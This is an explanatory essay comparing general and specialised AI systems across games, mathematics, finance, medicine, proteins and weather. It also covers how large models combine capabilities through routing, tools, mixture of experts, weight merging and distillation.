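The team kept several games out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, which was not built on Gemini, completed tasks in two. In The Gunk, a story-driven game, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. The game has an unfamiliar suction tool, and SIMA 2 worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use it. It could also find its way to landmarks in realistic scenes generated by another DeepMind model, Genie 3.

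People familiar with video games but new to these ones succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of those in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The SIMA Team say that their agent is approaching this level. The comparison favors the agent because it deliberately counts only first attempts, and the team noticed that people understood a new game after two or three tasks. People also ran out of time more often than the agent, which tended to fail by exploring badly.

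SIMA 2 is still better evidence of shared machinery than Gato was. All its game training was in English, yet it follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and a pair of emojis showing an axe and a tree. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it walked to the red one. Nobody had recorded players following such commands, so the network must be using what it learned from text to control the keyboard.

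Training on games also made the model worse at other tasks. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on a programming test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. The team had mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the game recordings to prevent this. They describe the losses as modest, but a drop of almost a fifth in science is a lot to lose in exchange for learning to play games.

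SIMA 2 can also improve at an unfamiliar game without more human recordings. In ASKA, the team had it attempt a fixed set of tasks, used a Gemini model to score videos of the attempts, and then trained it on the results. Over several rounds, its scores rose past the threshold for success on the whole set, and it outscored human players on some tasks. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's move away from human games, but the rules of Go determine who won, while SIMA 2 relies on another model's scores and learns from any mistakes in them.

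## Specialised systems against general models in mathematics, finance and science

Gato usually did worse than the specialised systems that supplied its training data, and general language models lose easily to chess programs. A buyer might still choose the general system, because price matters as well as quality. Outside games, general models have taken over most work that consists of reading, writing and reasoning. They have not replaced specialised systems where the output is a large set of precise numbers, or where a program that needs little computing power can give an answer that is certain to be correct.

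### When one general system is cheaper

Suppose that a specialist costs *C* to build for each task. A general system costs *G* to build once, plus *a* to adapt it to each task. For *n* tasks, the general system is cheaper when

G + na < nC

If adapting costs less than building from scratch, the general route is cheaper once *n* is greater than G / (C − a). With invented figures of C = 1,000, G = 999 and a = 1, in billions of dollars, both routes cost 1,000 for one task. For two tasks, the general route costs 1,001 and the specialists cost 2,000. For a hundred, the general route costs 1,099 and the specialists cost 100,000.

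The general system is cheaper under these figures because one specialist costs as much as the whole general model. If a specialist costs only 10, the two routes cost the same at 111 tasks, and specialists are cheaper for fewer tasks. Training a separate network for each job therefore made sense when networks were small and cheap, as most were in 2018.

With separate specialists, automation spreads gradually, starting with the most profitable tasks. With a general system, very little is automated until somebody has spent the 999, and then one task after another is automated quickly. This would be the kind of "lumpy" advance that Hanson doubted. There would also be only a few suppliers, since few companies can afford *G*.

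The weak point is *a*, which is small only if what the general model has already learned helps with the new task. The inequality therefore assumes transfer and cannot be evidence for it. It also assumes that the adapted model does the job as well as the specialist would.

Running costs can reverse the result. Suppose a company saves $1 million in development by renting a general model instead of building a small specialist. If the general model costs 1 cent per translated sentence and the specialist costs a tenth of a cent, the higher running cost cancels the saving after about 111 million sentences, which a large website could reach. The obvious remedy is to adapt the general model to translation and then distil it into a smaller one. The resulting specialist is derived from a general model, so its builder doesn't have to start from scratch.

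### Drexler's economy of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected specialised systems to remain the normal form of AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services, such as translating, driving, proving theorems and developing new services. Drexler argued that such a collection, if it was well integrated and could always be extended, would itself be general intelligence, although no single system in it had all the abilities.

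Drexler's main reason was that knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can train at the same time because each subject depends little on the others, and the company would gain little by merging their daily work. Whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what they know. Drexler thought the same would be true of machines. He also pointed out that researchers had found it difficult to transfer learning even between similar games, and asked why anyone should expect an advantage from training one system on conversation, driving and AI research together.

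A single interface to such a collection has to match each request to a service. Drexler suggested describing requests and services as lists of numbers that act as coordinates, placing each request close to the services that suit it. Broader services cover larger regions of this space. A request to label the objects in a photograph of Mars might fall into a gap between services trained on cities and on deserts. A slower and more expensive service would then fill the gap by training a new network, perhaps starting from the desert one.

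With this design, specialist systems cost less than *nC*. A vision service trained once can work in cars, warehouses and hospitals, and Drexler counted this reuse as a form of transfer. The comparison is therefore between sharing work inside one set of weights and sharing it between separate components.

Some of the report has aged badly. Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. GPT-3, which appeared the following year, gave a rough idea of what that would mean. But he also expected neural networks to use conventional software for physical modelling, image rendering and symbolic mathematics, much as people do, and they now do so routinely.

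### Hanson on making and buying

Hanson sided with Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, written when Drexler's report was new. Hanson had earlier argued that innovation seldom comes in large lumps, while Drexler's argument was about tasks. A task is lumpy if it has a wide scope and splitting it between several services would be much less efficient.

Hanson quoted critics who expected large lumps, meaning broad systems rather than many separate services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that deep learning shows that training a system end to end works better than building it from designed parts, wherever end-to-end training is possible. He expected separate services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, but a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Another critic wrote that if many services need similar faculties, unifying them would probably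 be more efficient. This critic added that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that combining modules for a new task requires a broad understanding of the world.

Hanson answered with the economics of firms. Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to dominate each industry, but most scholars now think that unregulated firms would not grow that large. Economists explain the size of firms partly by whether they make or buy what they need. A firm does better to make things that it must coordinate closely with its central decisions or can't easily specify in a contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought the critics were repeating an old mistake about firms. He also thought they were making a beginner's mistake about software by underestimating how hard it is to build a large system without internal structure. Even the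 best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, he wrote, and systems with much wider scope would need more.

One objection to the comparison with firms, which a commenter raised against Hanson's 2023 essay, is that training coordinates a network in a way that no manager can coordinate a workforce. Hanson's test is still useful when applied to the model itself. A general model should do a task internally when the task is hard to specify and depends on everything else in the conversation. It should hand the task to an outside specialist when it can state the request exactly and use the answer without changing it.

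### The mathematical olympiad

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison, because specialised and general systems attempted the same annual exam, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a year apart. The IMO gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together became the first AI system to reach medal standard. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Very few people write mathematics this way, so there was little training data. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal statements. It learned much as AlphaZero did. A language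 model suggested steps, a search tried them, and each proof that Lean accepted became training data. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on them until it found a full solution.

AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives everything that follows from the known facts about a diagram. When the engine cannot complete a proof without a point or line that is not in the diagram, the language model suggests one. For the 2024 olympiad problem, the language model proposed a point E on a certain line so that the angle AEB was a right angle. This produced several pairs of similar triangles, which led to the result. The system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in its own language. It could only attempt problems that this language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry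 with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language covered 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000, up from 66% for the first version.

In 2025, Google DeepMind entered a version of its general model Gemini in a reasoning mode called Deep Think, and OpenAI tested an experimental language model of its own. Both read the problems as the students did and wrote ordinary prose:

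| System | Score (of 42) | Time | Language of the proofs | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Lean and a geometry language | Two prominent mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 35 | The students' time limit | Ordinary prose | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's model (2025) | 35 | The students' time limit | Ordinary prose | Former medallists chosen by OpenAI |

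Google DeepMind's specialised systems finished one point below a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five students managed, but that the systems solved neither combinatorics problem. People had to translate all six problems into formal language. In 2025, two general models needed no such translation, and both solved problems 1 to 5 but missed problem 6 (Willison, 2025).

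The rise from 28 to 35 points is one extra problem on a different exam paper, so it is weak evidence about which approach was stronger. The reductions in time and human help are stronger evidence. Formal systems were still close on score in 2025, when ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which works in Lean, proved five of the six problems with more time than the students had.

The specialised and general systems were also less different than their labels suggest. AlphaProof contained a pretrained language model, and another language model prepared its training problems. The 2025 Gemini model had extra preparation for mathematics, so both *a* and *G* in the inequality apply to it. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) mentions new reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions, and some general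 hints on approaching olympiad problems. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct and complete but did not examine the system that produced them.

By 2026 the examination had become too easy to separate the leading models. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company known abroad as RedNote, both announced perfect scores, which seven of the 666 students also achieved. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a set time. Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the problems to four more systems: models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and a system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. Specialist developers were therefore still active alongside the makers of general models. Das reported full marks for all four systems, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top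 maths contest* (2026). These results are less secure because AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) explains.

### FrontierMath and the return of Lean

Research mathematics is a harder test than the olympiad. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems have definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and reissued Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that also writes software and answers everyday questions, scored 97.6% on the new set that September. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model then solved the one problem that no AI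 had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two percentages come from different versions of the test, but corrections on that scale can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%. General models had learned to find answers to problems that professional mathematicians consider hard. However, FrontierMath checks only the answer, and a model can get the right answer without a sound proof.

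Google DeepMind noted in 2024 that a language model writing a proof in ordinary prose can include a plausible but false step, which someone then has to notice. Two graders can read six olympiad solutions carefully. But in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, too many for a small group of referees to check in a reasonable time. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

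So general models replaced AlphaProof in finding proofs, while Lean still checked them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) explains that the earlier specialists depended on reliable checking both to produce training data and to search through possible steps. A general model can look for an idea without the checker, then use the checker to make sure the idea works. Luong and Lockhart expected this in 2025, when they wrote that their team was still developing its formal systems and that agents combining fluent language with verified reasoning would become valuable tools.

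Lean is the ideal supplier by Hanson's test. It either accepts or rejects a proof, and running it takes much less computation than running a large model. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses what the mathematician wanted to know.

### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, the best-known financial language model, in March 2023. It had 50 billion weights and trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from the company's own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text. On financial tasks it clearly beat the open general models of similar size that Bloomberg compared it with.

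Its lead over general models lasted a few months at most. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran OpenAI's models on some of the same tests:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Answering a series of questions about a financial report | 43 | 76 |
| Finding the names of people, places and companies | 61 | 57 |

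GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on tasks that required reasoning or a feel for language. It did slightly worse at picking out names, a task with strict conventions about what to label. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but it was almost certainly much larger and more expensive to train than BloombergGPT. The comparison therefore shows that a private archive of financial text helped less than a bigger general model, not that financial data is useless. This is a problem for Evans's claim that only data about turbines helps with turbines.

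A general model also overtook a specialised one in medicine. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% in 2023 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Later that year, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without any further medical training. They put similar solved questions in the prompt, had the model reason before answering, and took a vote over several attempts with the options shuffled. Each question required several runs of an expensive model, so some of the cost moved from training to use.

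Both of these comparisons involve models of different sizes from different companies. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing each medical model with the general model its developers had started from. They also chose the best prompt for each model separately. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical language models were better in 12.1% of cases, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. The extra medical training mostly didn't help, probably because the general models had already been trained on a great deal of medical text.

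*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two commercial assistants designed for clinical work, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better on 1,000 test items, and GPT-5 came first. Half of the comparison used HealthBench, which was designed by GPT-5's developer, OpenAI, so GPT-5's first place deserves some caution. Benchmark scores also reflect little of what a hospital may want most from a clinical product, such as links to approved sources and a supplier that accepts responsibility.

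Small specialists can still compete if they learn from a large general model. Fin-R1, a financial model from 2025, has only 7 billion weights. Its developers started with a small general model from Alibaba and trained it on financial reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly a hundred times larger. They reported that Fin-R1 came close to DeepSeek-R1 overall and beat it on two question-answering tests about financial reports. Fin-R1 fits the running-cost argument because it is a cheap specialist derived from a general model. Its developers paid something much closer to *a* than to the whole of *C*, which BloombergGPT's developers paid.

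### Proteins and weather

GPT-4 and later language models have not displaced AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. AlphaFold 2, which won a prediction contest by a wide margin in 2020, compares this string with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines these clues with what it learned from about 170,000 known structures. Its errors on the main chain were typically around one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

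AlphaFold takes a sequence of amino acids, which resembles text, and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. A protein of 400 amino acids has roughly 3,000 atoms besides hydrogen, each with three coordinates, so the output is about 9,000 precise numbers. Next-token prediction is poorly suited to this because its loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct digit is 4, a model gets no credit for preferring 5 to 9, even though 5 is closer. AlphaFold's loss measures how far each atom is from its correct position. Its designers also built in some geometry, so that rotating the whole protein does not change the prediction.

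Weather forecasting shows how much faster a specialised model can be than a language model. GraphCast, a DeepMind model published in 2023, divides the globe into a grid with about 1,038,000 points. At each point it predicts 227 quantities, including temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, so one forecast six hours ahead contains about 236 million numbers. A language model that expressed each number as a single token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need about 27 days to produce that forecast. GraphCast produces ten days of forecasts in under a minute on one of Google's chips.

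GraphCast also had suitable data, 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. That forecast also came from a specialised system, a program that solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. The European forecasting centre that runs the program began operating its own neural network in February 2025 and kept running the physical model alongside it. The networks still depend on physical models, which helped to reconstruct the past weather the networks learn from and help to estimate the present weather they start with.

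Narrow capabilities have merged within these fields. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, a task that used to require several programs. But it is still specialised in molecules. It uses methods from other areas, including attention and diffusion, but has its own weights.

General models therefore tend to call these specialists as tools. Google's AI co-scientist, a Gemini-based system announced in 2025, proposes research hypotheses and can use AlphaFold while doing so. Hanson's test would suggest this division of labour. AlphaFold takes a string of letters and returns a list of coordinates, whereas deciding which protein is worth studying draws on everything the model has read about a disease.

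A general model can replace a specialised system even when the specialist has a simple interface. AlphaProof took in a formal statement and returned a proof, but general models took over its work at the mathematical olympiad within a year. To stay in use, a specialist also has to remain better or cheaper at the job. AlphaFold and GraphCast do, because the numbers they produce are inefficient to write as text and hard to learn from text.

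## How today's large models are assembled from specialists

A general model that calls AlphaFold leaves the specialist outside its own weights. Developers also have tighter ways to combine capabilities, and in the tightest the specialists disappear into the finished model. From loosest to tightest:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What the capabilities share | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
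| Routing | Several finished models | One product | An interface | A request goes to the wrong model |
| Tools | A model and outside programs | One product | An interface, and the model's skill in using it | The model calls the wrong tool or misreads the result |
| Mixture of experts | One untrained network divided into blocks | One model that uses a few blocks at a time | One set of weights, used in part for each token | A few blocks get most of the work |
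| Weight merging | Specialists with a common origin | One model | All the weights | The specialists' changes cancel out |
| Distillation | Specialists acting as teachers | One model | All the weights | The student falls short of its teachers, or cannot pass them |

### Routing

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, was several models behind one chat window. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needs tools, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as which answers users prefer and when they switch models manually. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*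 (2025) presented the router as a convenience, since users no longer had to pick the right model themselves.

A router can make a product worse without any change to the models behind it. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are hard. Both models get 95% of the easy questions right, but on the hard ones the fast model gets 40% right and the reasoning model 90%. With a perfect router, the product answers about 93 or 94 questions correctly. If the router sends ten of the hard questions to the fast model instead, the product gets about five fewer right. Something like this happened when GPT-5 launched. The router broke down for part of the day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much dumber.

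OpenAI wrote that it planned to integrate these capabilities into a single model "in the near future", but it had not done so by the end of 2025. GPT-5.1, released that November, again came as separate Instant and Thinking models. In December OpenAI stopped automatically routing free-plan users between models and gave them the fast model unless they asked for the thinking model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with three modes, from quick replies to very long reasoning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for the modes, with different penalties for long answers, and then distilled them into one model. That model also does part of a router's job. Chatbots commonly use a separate small model to decide whether a question needs a web search, and that model has to reread the conversation from the start. In DeepSeek-V4, a special token at the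 end of the conversation makes the main model decide instead, reusing calculations it has already done.

### Tools and harnesses

A router picks a model before the answer begins, whereas a model with tools can call other systems while it is answering. The software that manages the model's memory, tools and steps, called a harness, first lists the available tools in the prompt. When the model writes a block of text naming a tool and its inputs, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The tool may be a search engine, a chess program or another language model.

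The tools can be simple. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a programming agent whose three tools run a command, replace text in a file, and mark the job as finished. The search agent's tools search the web, open a page, and find text in it. Xiaomi trained the model on about 120,000 programming tasks and 150,000 search tasks. It rewarded the programming agent when its code passed automatic tests.

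The search engine stays outside the weights, but the skill of using it is inside them and seems fairly separate from other skills. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started from a small model that scored 50.1 on a test of calling software functions. Further training in mathematics, programming, science or following instructions left the score between 49.6 and 50.6, while training on tool use raised it to 59.1.

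DeepSeek changed the format of its tool calls because the model made fewer errors with quotation marks and similar characters in the new one. The same model can also score very differently under two harnesses, as happened on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, so a test score measures the model and harness together.

### Mixture of experts

The name "mixture of experts" suggests a panel with a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer. The design is something else. It replaces the small network that processes each token in a transformer layer with many such networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. In a common form, the gate gives expert *i* a score sᵢ for the token's vector *x*, keeps the set *T* of the *k* highest-scoring experts, and computes

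y = Σ_{i∈T} gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ_{j∈T} exp(sⱼ)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the gate keeps the top two, their outputs get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts don't run on this token.

Using only a few experts for each token saves computation. MiMo-V2-Flash has 256 experts in nearly every layer and uses eight per token, so only 15 billion of its 309 billion weights are active at a time. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, or about 3%.

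The experts start with random weights and no assigned subjects. They learn together with the gate, which chooses experts separately for each token in each layer. In DeepSeek-V4's first three expert layers, however, a fixed rule chooses experts based only on the token, so "cell" goes to the same experts in a biology textbook and in a prison novel.

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether the experts in these models come to specialise by subject. In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this type, checked which experts handled text from different sources. As *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts, they found little systematic variation between sources and concluded that the choice of expert followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* repeated the test on a newer model and found that some experts strongly preferred particular sources. It also points out that an expert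 might specialise in a scattered set of very small domains, which a comparison of whole sources would miss.

A single expert seldom dominates in a large model, so *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) looked at groups of experts. It reports a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found slightly more evidence of specialization by identifying individual neurons that matter for only one domain. Each expert contained a mixture of neurons for different domains, but in every domain and layer tested, some experts held more than their share of that domain's neurons.

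The kind of input may affect how a model weights its experts more than the subject does. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined three models on text and images from medicine, mathematics and satellite photography. The weight that the gate gave to the top-ranked expert differed much more between words and image patches than between the three fields, and on average it never exceeded half of the total.

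These studies show some specialisation by subject, but too little to treat an expert as a removable medical or legal module. A mixture-of-experts model is a single network that leaves most of its weights unused at each step, and its name is no evidence that developers assembled it from specialists.

The gate also causes problems. It can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, so developers correct for imbalance during training. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in its training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the gate seemed to make worse. In an earlier model, DeepSeek had found that the software for generating answers and the software for training could choose different experts for the same text. It fixed this by recording the choices made during generation and forcing the training software to repeat them.

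### Weight merging

Real specialists enter the picture with weight merging. A developer makes several copies of one trained model, trains each copy further in one domain, and then combines the copies by arithmetic. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original and θᵢ those of specialist *i*. The difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is called a task vector, and task arithmetic adds the scaled differences back to the original:

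θ_merged = θ₀ + λ Σᵢ τᵢ

If a network has just two weights, (1, 1), training it on translation might change them to (2, 1), and training a second copy of the original on chess might change them to (1, 3). The changes, (1, 0) and (0, 2), are the task vectors. Adding both to the original weights with the scaling factor λ set to 1 gives (2, 3), a merged network that contains both changes in full.

Now suppose training on chess had given (0, 1) instead. The task vectors are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which sum to zero, so the merged network is the same as the original for any value of λ and has lost everything the two specialists learned.

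Even the clean case is risky, because weights work in combination. The translation specialist never trained with a second weight of 3 and may not translate well with it. Developers therefore usually choose λ by trial and error. More elaborate methods drop the smallest changes and, where specialists change a weight in opposite directions, keep only the changes in the dominant direction.

Merging takes minutes once the specialists exist, and the merged model can perform nearly as well as they do. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and using tools, starting from models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They merged the five with λ = 0.6. Across eight tests, the merged 4-billion-weight model averaged 63.7, compared with 57.0 for the original model and 63.9 for the specialists,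 each tested only in its own domain.

The merged model's results were more uneven than the average shows. It beat the mathematics specialist on a 2026 competition, by 61.6 to 58.4, but on a hard test of following instructions it scored 41.0, while the instruction-following specialist scored 49.0. The task vectors may explain the difference. Those for mathematics, science and programming pointed partly in the same direction, so adding them strengthened what they had in common. The vector for following instructions was almost at right angles to the others, so they neither cancelled nor reinforced it, and λ had reduced it to 60% of its original size.

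Weight merging requires specialists that share an architecture and, in practice, a recent parent model, so it can't combine AlphaFold with a chatbot.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: specialists as authors

Distillation combines what the specialists do rather than the numbers inside them. Gato already learned by imitating specialist agents, and DeepSeek applied the idea to a leading language model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company proceeded as follows:

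1. It copied one pretrained model and trained each copy in one domain, with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The six specialised domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, programming as an agent and searching as an agent. DeepSeek also covered writing and general questions.
2. The specialists wrote answers in their own domains, both with and without long reasoning.
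3. DeepSeek trained the final model on these answers.
4. It then continued with reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together.

DeepSeek says that after the third step the model performed "only marginally below" the specialists and that the fourth step closed the gap. It gives no scores for the individual specialists, so both claims rest on the company's statement alone.

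DeepSeek also released DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning and penalised less for long answers. DeepSeek reports that it achieved gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad and in programming contests. The company would have had less reason to offer a reasoning specialist beside the general model if merging had caused no loss of performance.

### MiMo-V2-Flash: specialists as tutors

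A student model trained on a specialist's finished answers learns from the specialist's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including mistakes the specialist would not have made. To address this, Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher for that domain scores every token. The teachers covered search, programming, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.

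For a token yₜ that the student has written, the training signal is

Aₜ = log [π_teacher(yₜ) / π_student(yₜ)] + α A_outcome

where π is the probability that a model gives to that token at that point, and the last term rewards an answer that turns out to be good. Suppose the student wrote "7" with a probability of 0.5 and the mathematics teacher would have given it 0.1. The first term is log 0.2 = −1.61, and training makes "7" less likely there. If the student's probability was 0.4 and the teacher's is 0.8, the term is +0.69 and "7" becomes more likely. A long answer by the student thus receives thousands of small corrections, where ordinary reinforcement learning may give it one verdict at the end.

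Xiaomi published the scores of student and teacher side by side. These are the seven tests on which a separately trained specialist was the best teacher:

| Test | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
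| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student scored higher than its specialist on five tests and came close on a sixth. On web search it gained only 2.9 of the 9.2 points available. On five further tests no specialist beat the student, so its teacher was a frozen copy of itself. The aim there was to avoid any loss, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The table shows one set of weights doing nearly everything that several specialists did, though Xiaomi's claim that the student could "perfectly master teacher expertise" is too strong.

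The method spread quickly. Xiaomi used it again for MiMo-V2.5, a model that also takes images, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the models built in similar ways. DeepSeek-V4 dropped the joint reinforcement learning of its predecessor and learned from more than ten teachers instead, with the loss

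L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities π_θ are from those of expert model *i*, and wᵢ is the importance of that expert. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each step, because using only the probability of the token the student had written made training unstable.

### Joint training as the alternative

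DeepSeek says this method practically avoids the losses that developers often see with weight merging or joint training. Researchers have since compared the approaches directly on much smaller models, with more mixed results.

*To Mix or To Merge* trained five specialists and distilled them into one model with 4 billion weights. It also trained a single model on all five domains at once. Averaged over nine tests, distillation scored 61.6, joint training 61.2, and the best weight merger 61.0. But joint training needed only 58% of the computing time, because it didn't require training five specialists first. When both approaches had similar budgets, joint training scored about four points higher.

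Wu and colleagues ran the same contest with their own specialists:

| | Mathematics (4 billion weights) | Following instructions (4 billion) | Average of eight tests (4 billion) | Average of eight tests (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Separate specialists | 58.4 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| Weight merging | 61.6 | 41.0 | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| Joint training | 59.0 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 54.6 |
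| Distillation | 57.5 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 53.2 |

No method performed best on both models. Joint training and weight merging did well in mathematics, where training in related subjects helps, but lost much of the specialist's skill at following instructions. Distillation kept that skill because the student had a dedicated teacher for it, but the student seldom did much better than its teachers. Wu and colleagues recommend merging when specialists already exist and money is short, joint training when there are no existing specialists, and distillation when keeping each specialist's gains matters most.

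The scores above are for single attempts. When each model had 32 attempts at each mathematics competition problem, none of the three methods produced a merged model that solved more problems than the original. Merging made the models more reliable at problems already within reach, which is useful in a product, but it did not widen their range of ability.

### When the specialists have drifted apart

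Distillation looks much worse in some other experiments. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured how much of the specialists' advantage ends up in the student:

recovery = (merged model − starting model) / (specialists − starting model)

The starting model had 3 billion weights and scored 25.67. Its three specialists, each answering only questions in its own domain, scored 32.35, a gain of 6.68 points. Plain multi-teacher distillation scored 28.05, which recovered 2.38 points, or 35.6%, of that gain. Joint training recovered 49.3% and task arithmetic 71.7%.

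The problem was an imbalance in how many tokens each domain contributed, and the teachers did not seem to contradict each other much. Solutions in mathematics and programming run to thousands of tokens, while answers that test instruction-following are short. Instruction-following made up 20.3% of the questions but only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from, so its teacher had almost no influence. Gao and colleagues balanced the domains by tokens, gave more weight to whichever domain was furthest behind, and updated the student's own probabilities more often. Recovery rose to 83.4%.

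Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, instead blame how far specialists can drift from their common origin. Their six specialists, made at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, were trained on a large scale, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. To measure the drift, they compared the 32 tokens that the student and the specialist each rated most likely at each point. For general reasoning, only 69% of these were the same. A student can learn little from a specialist whose most likely next tokens are not among its own.

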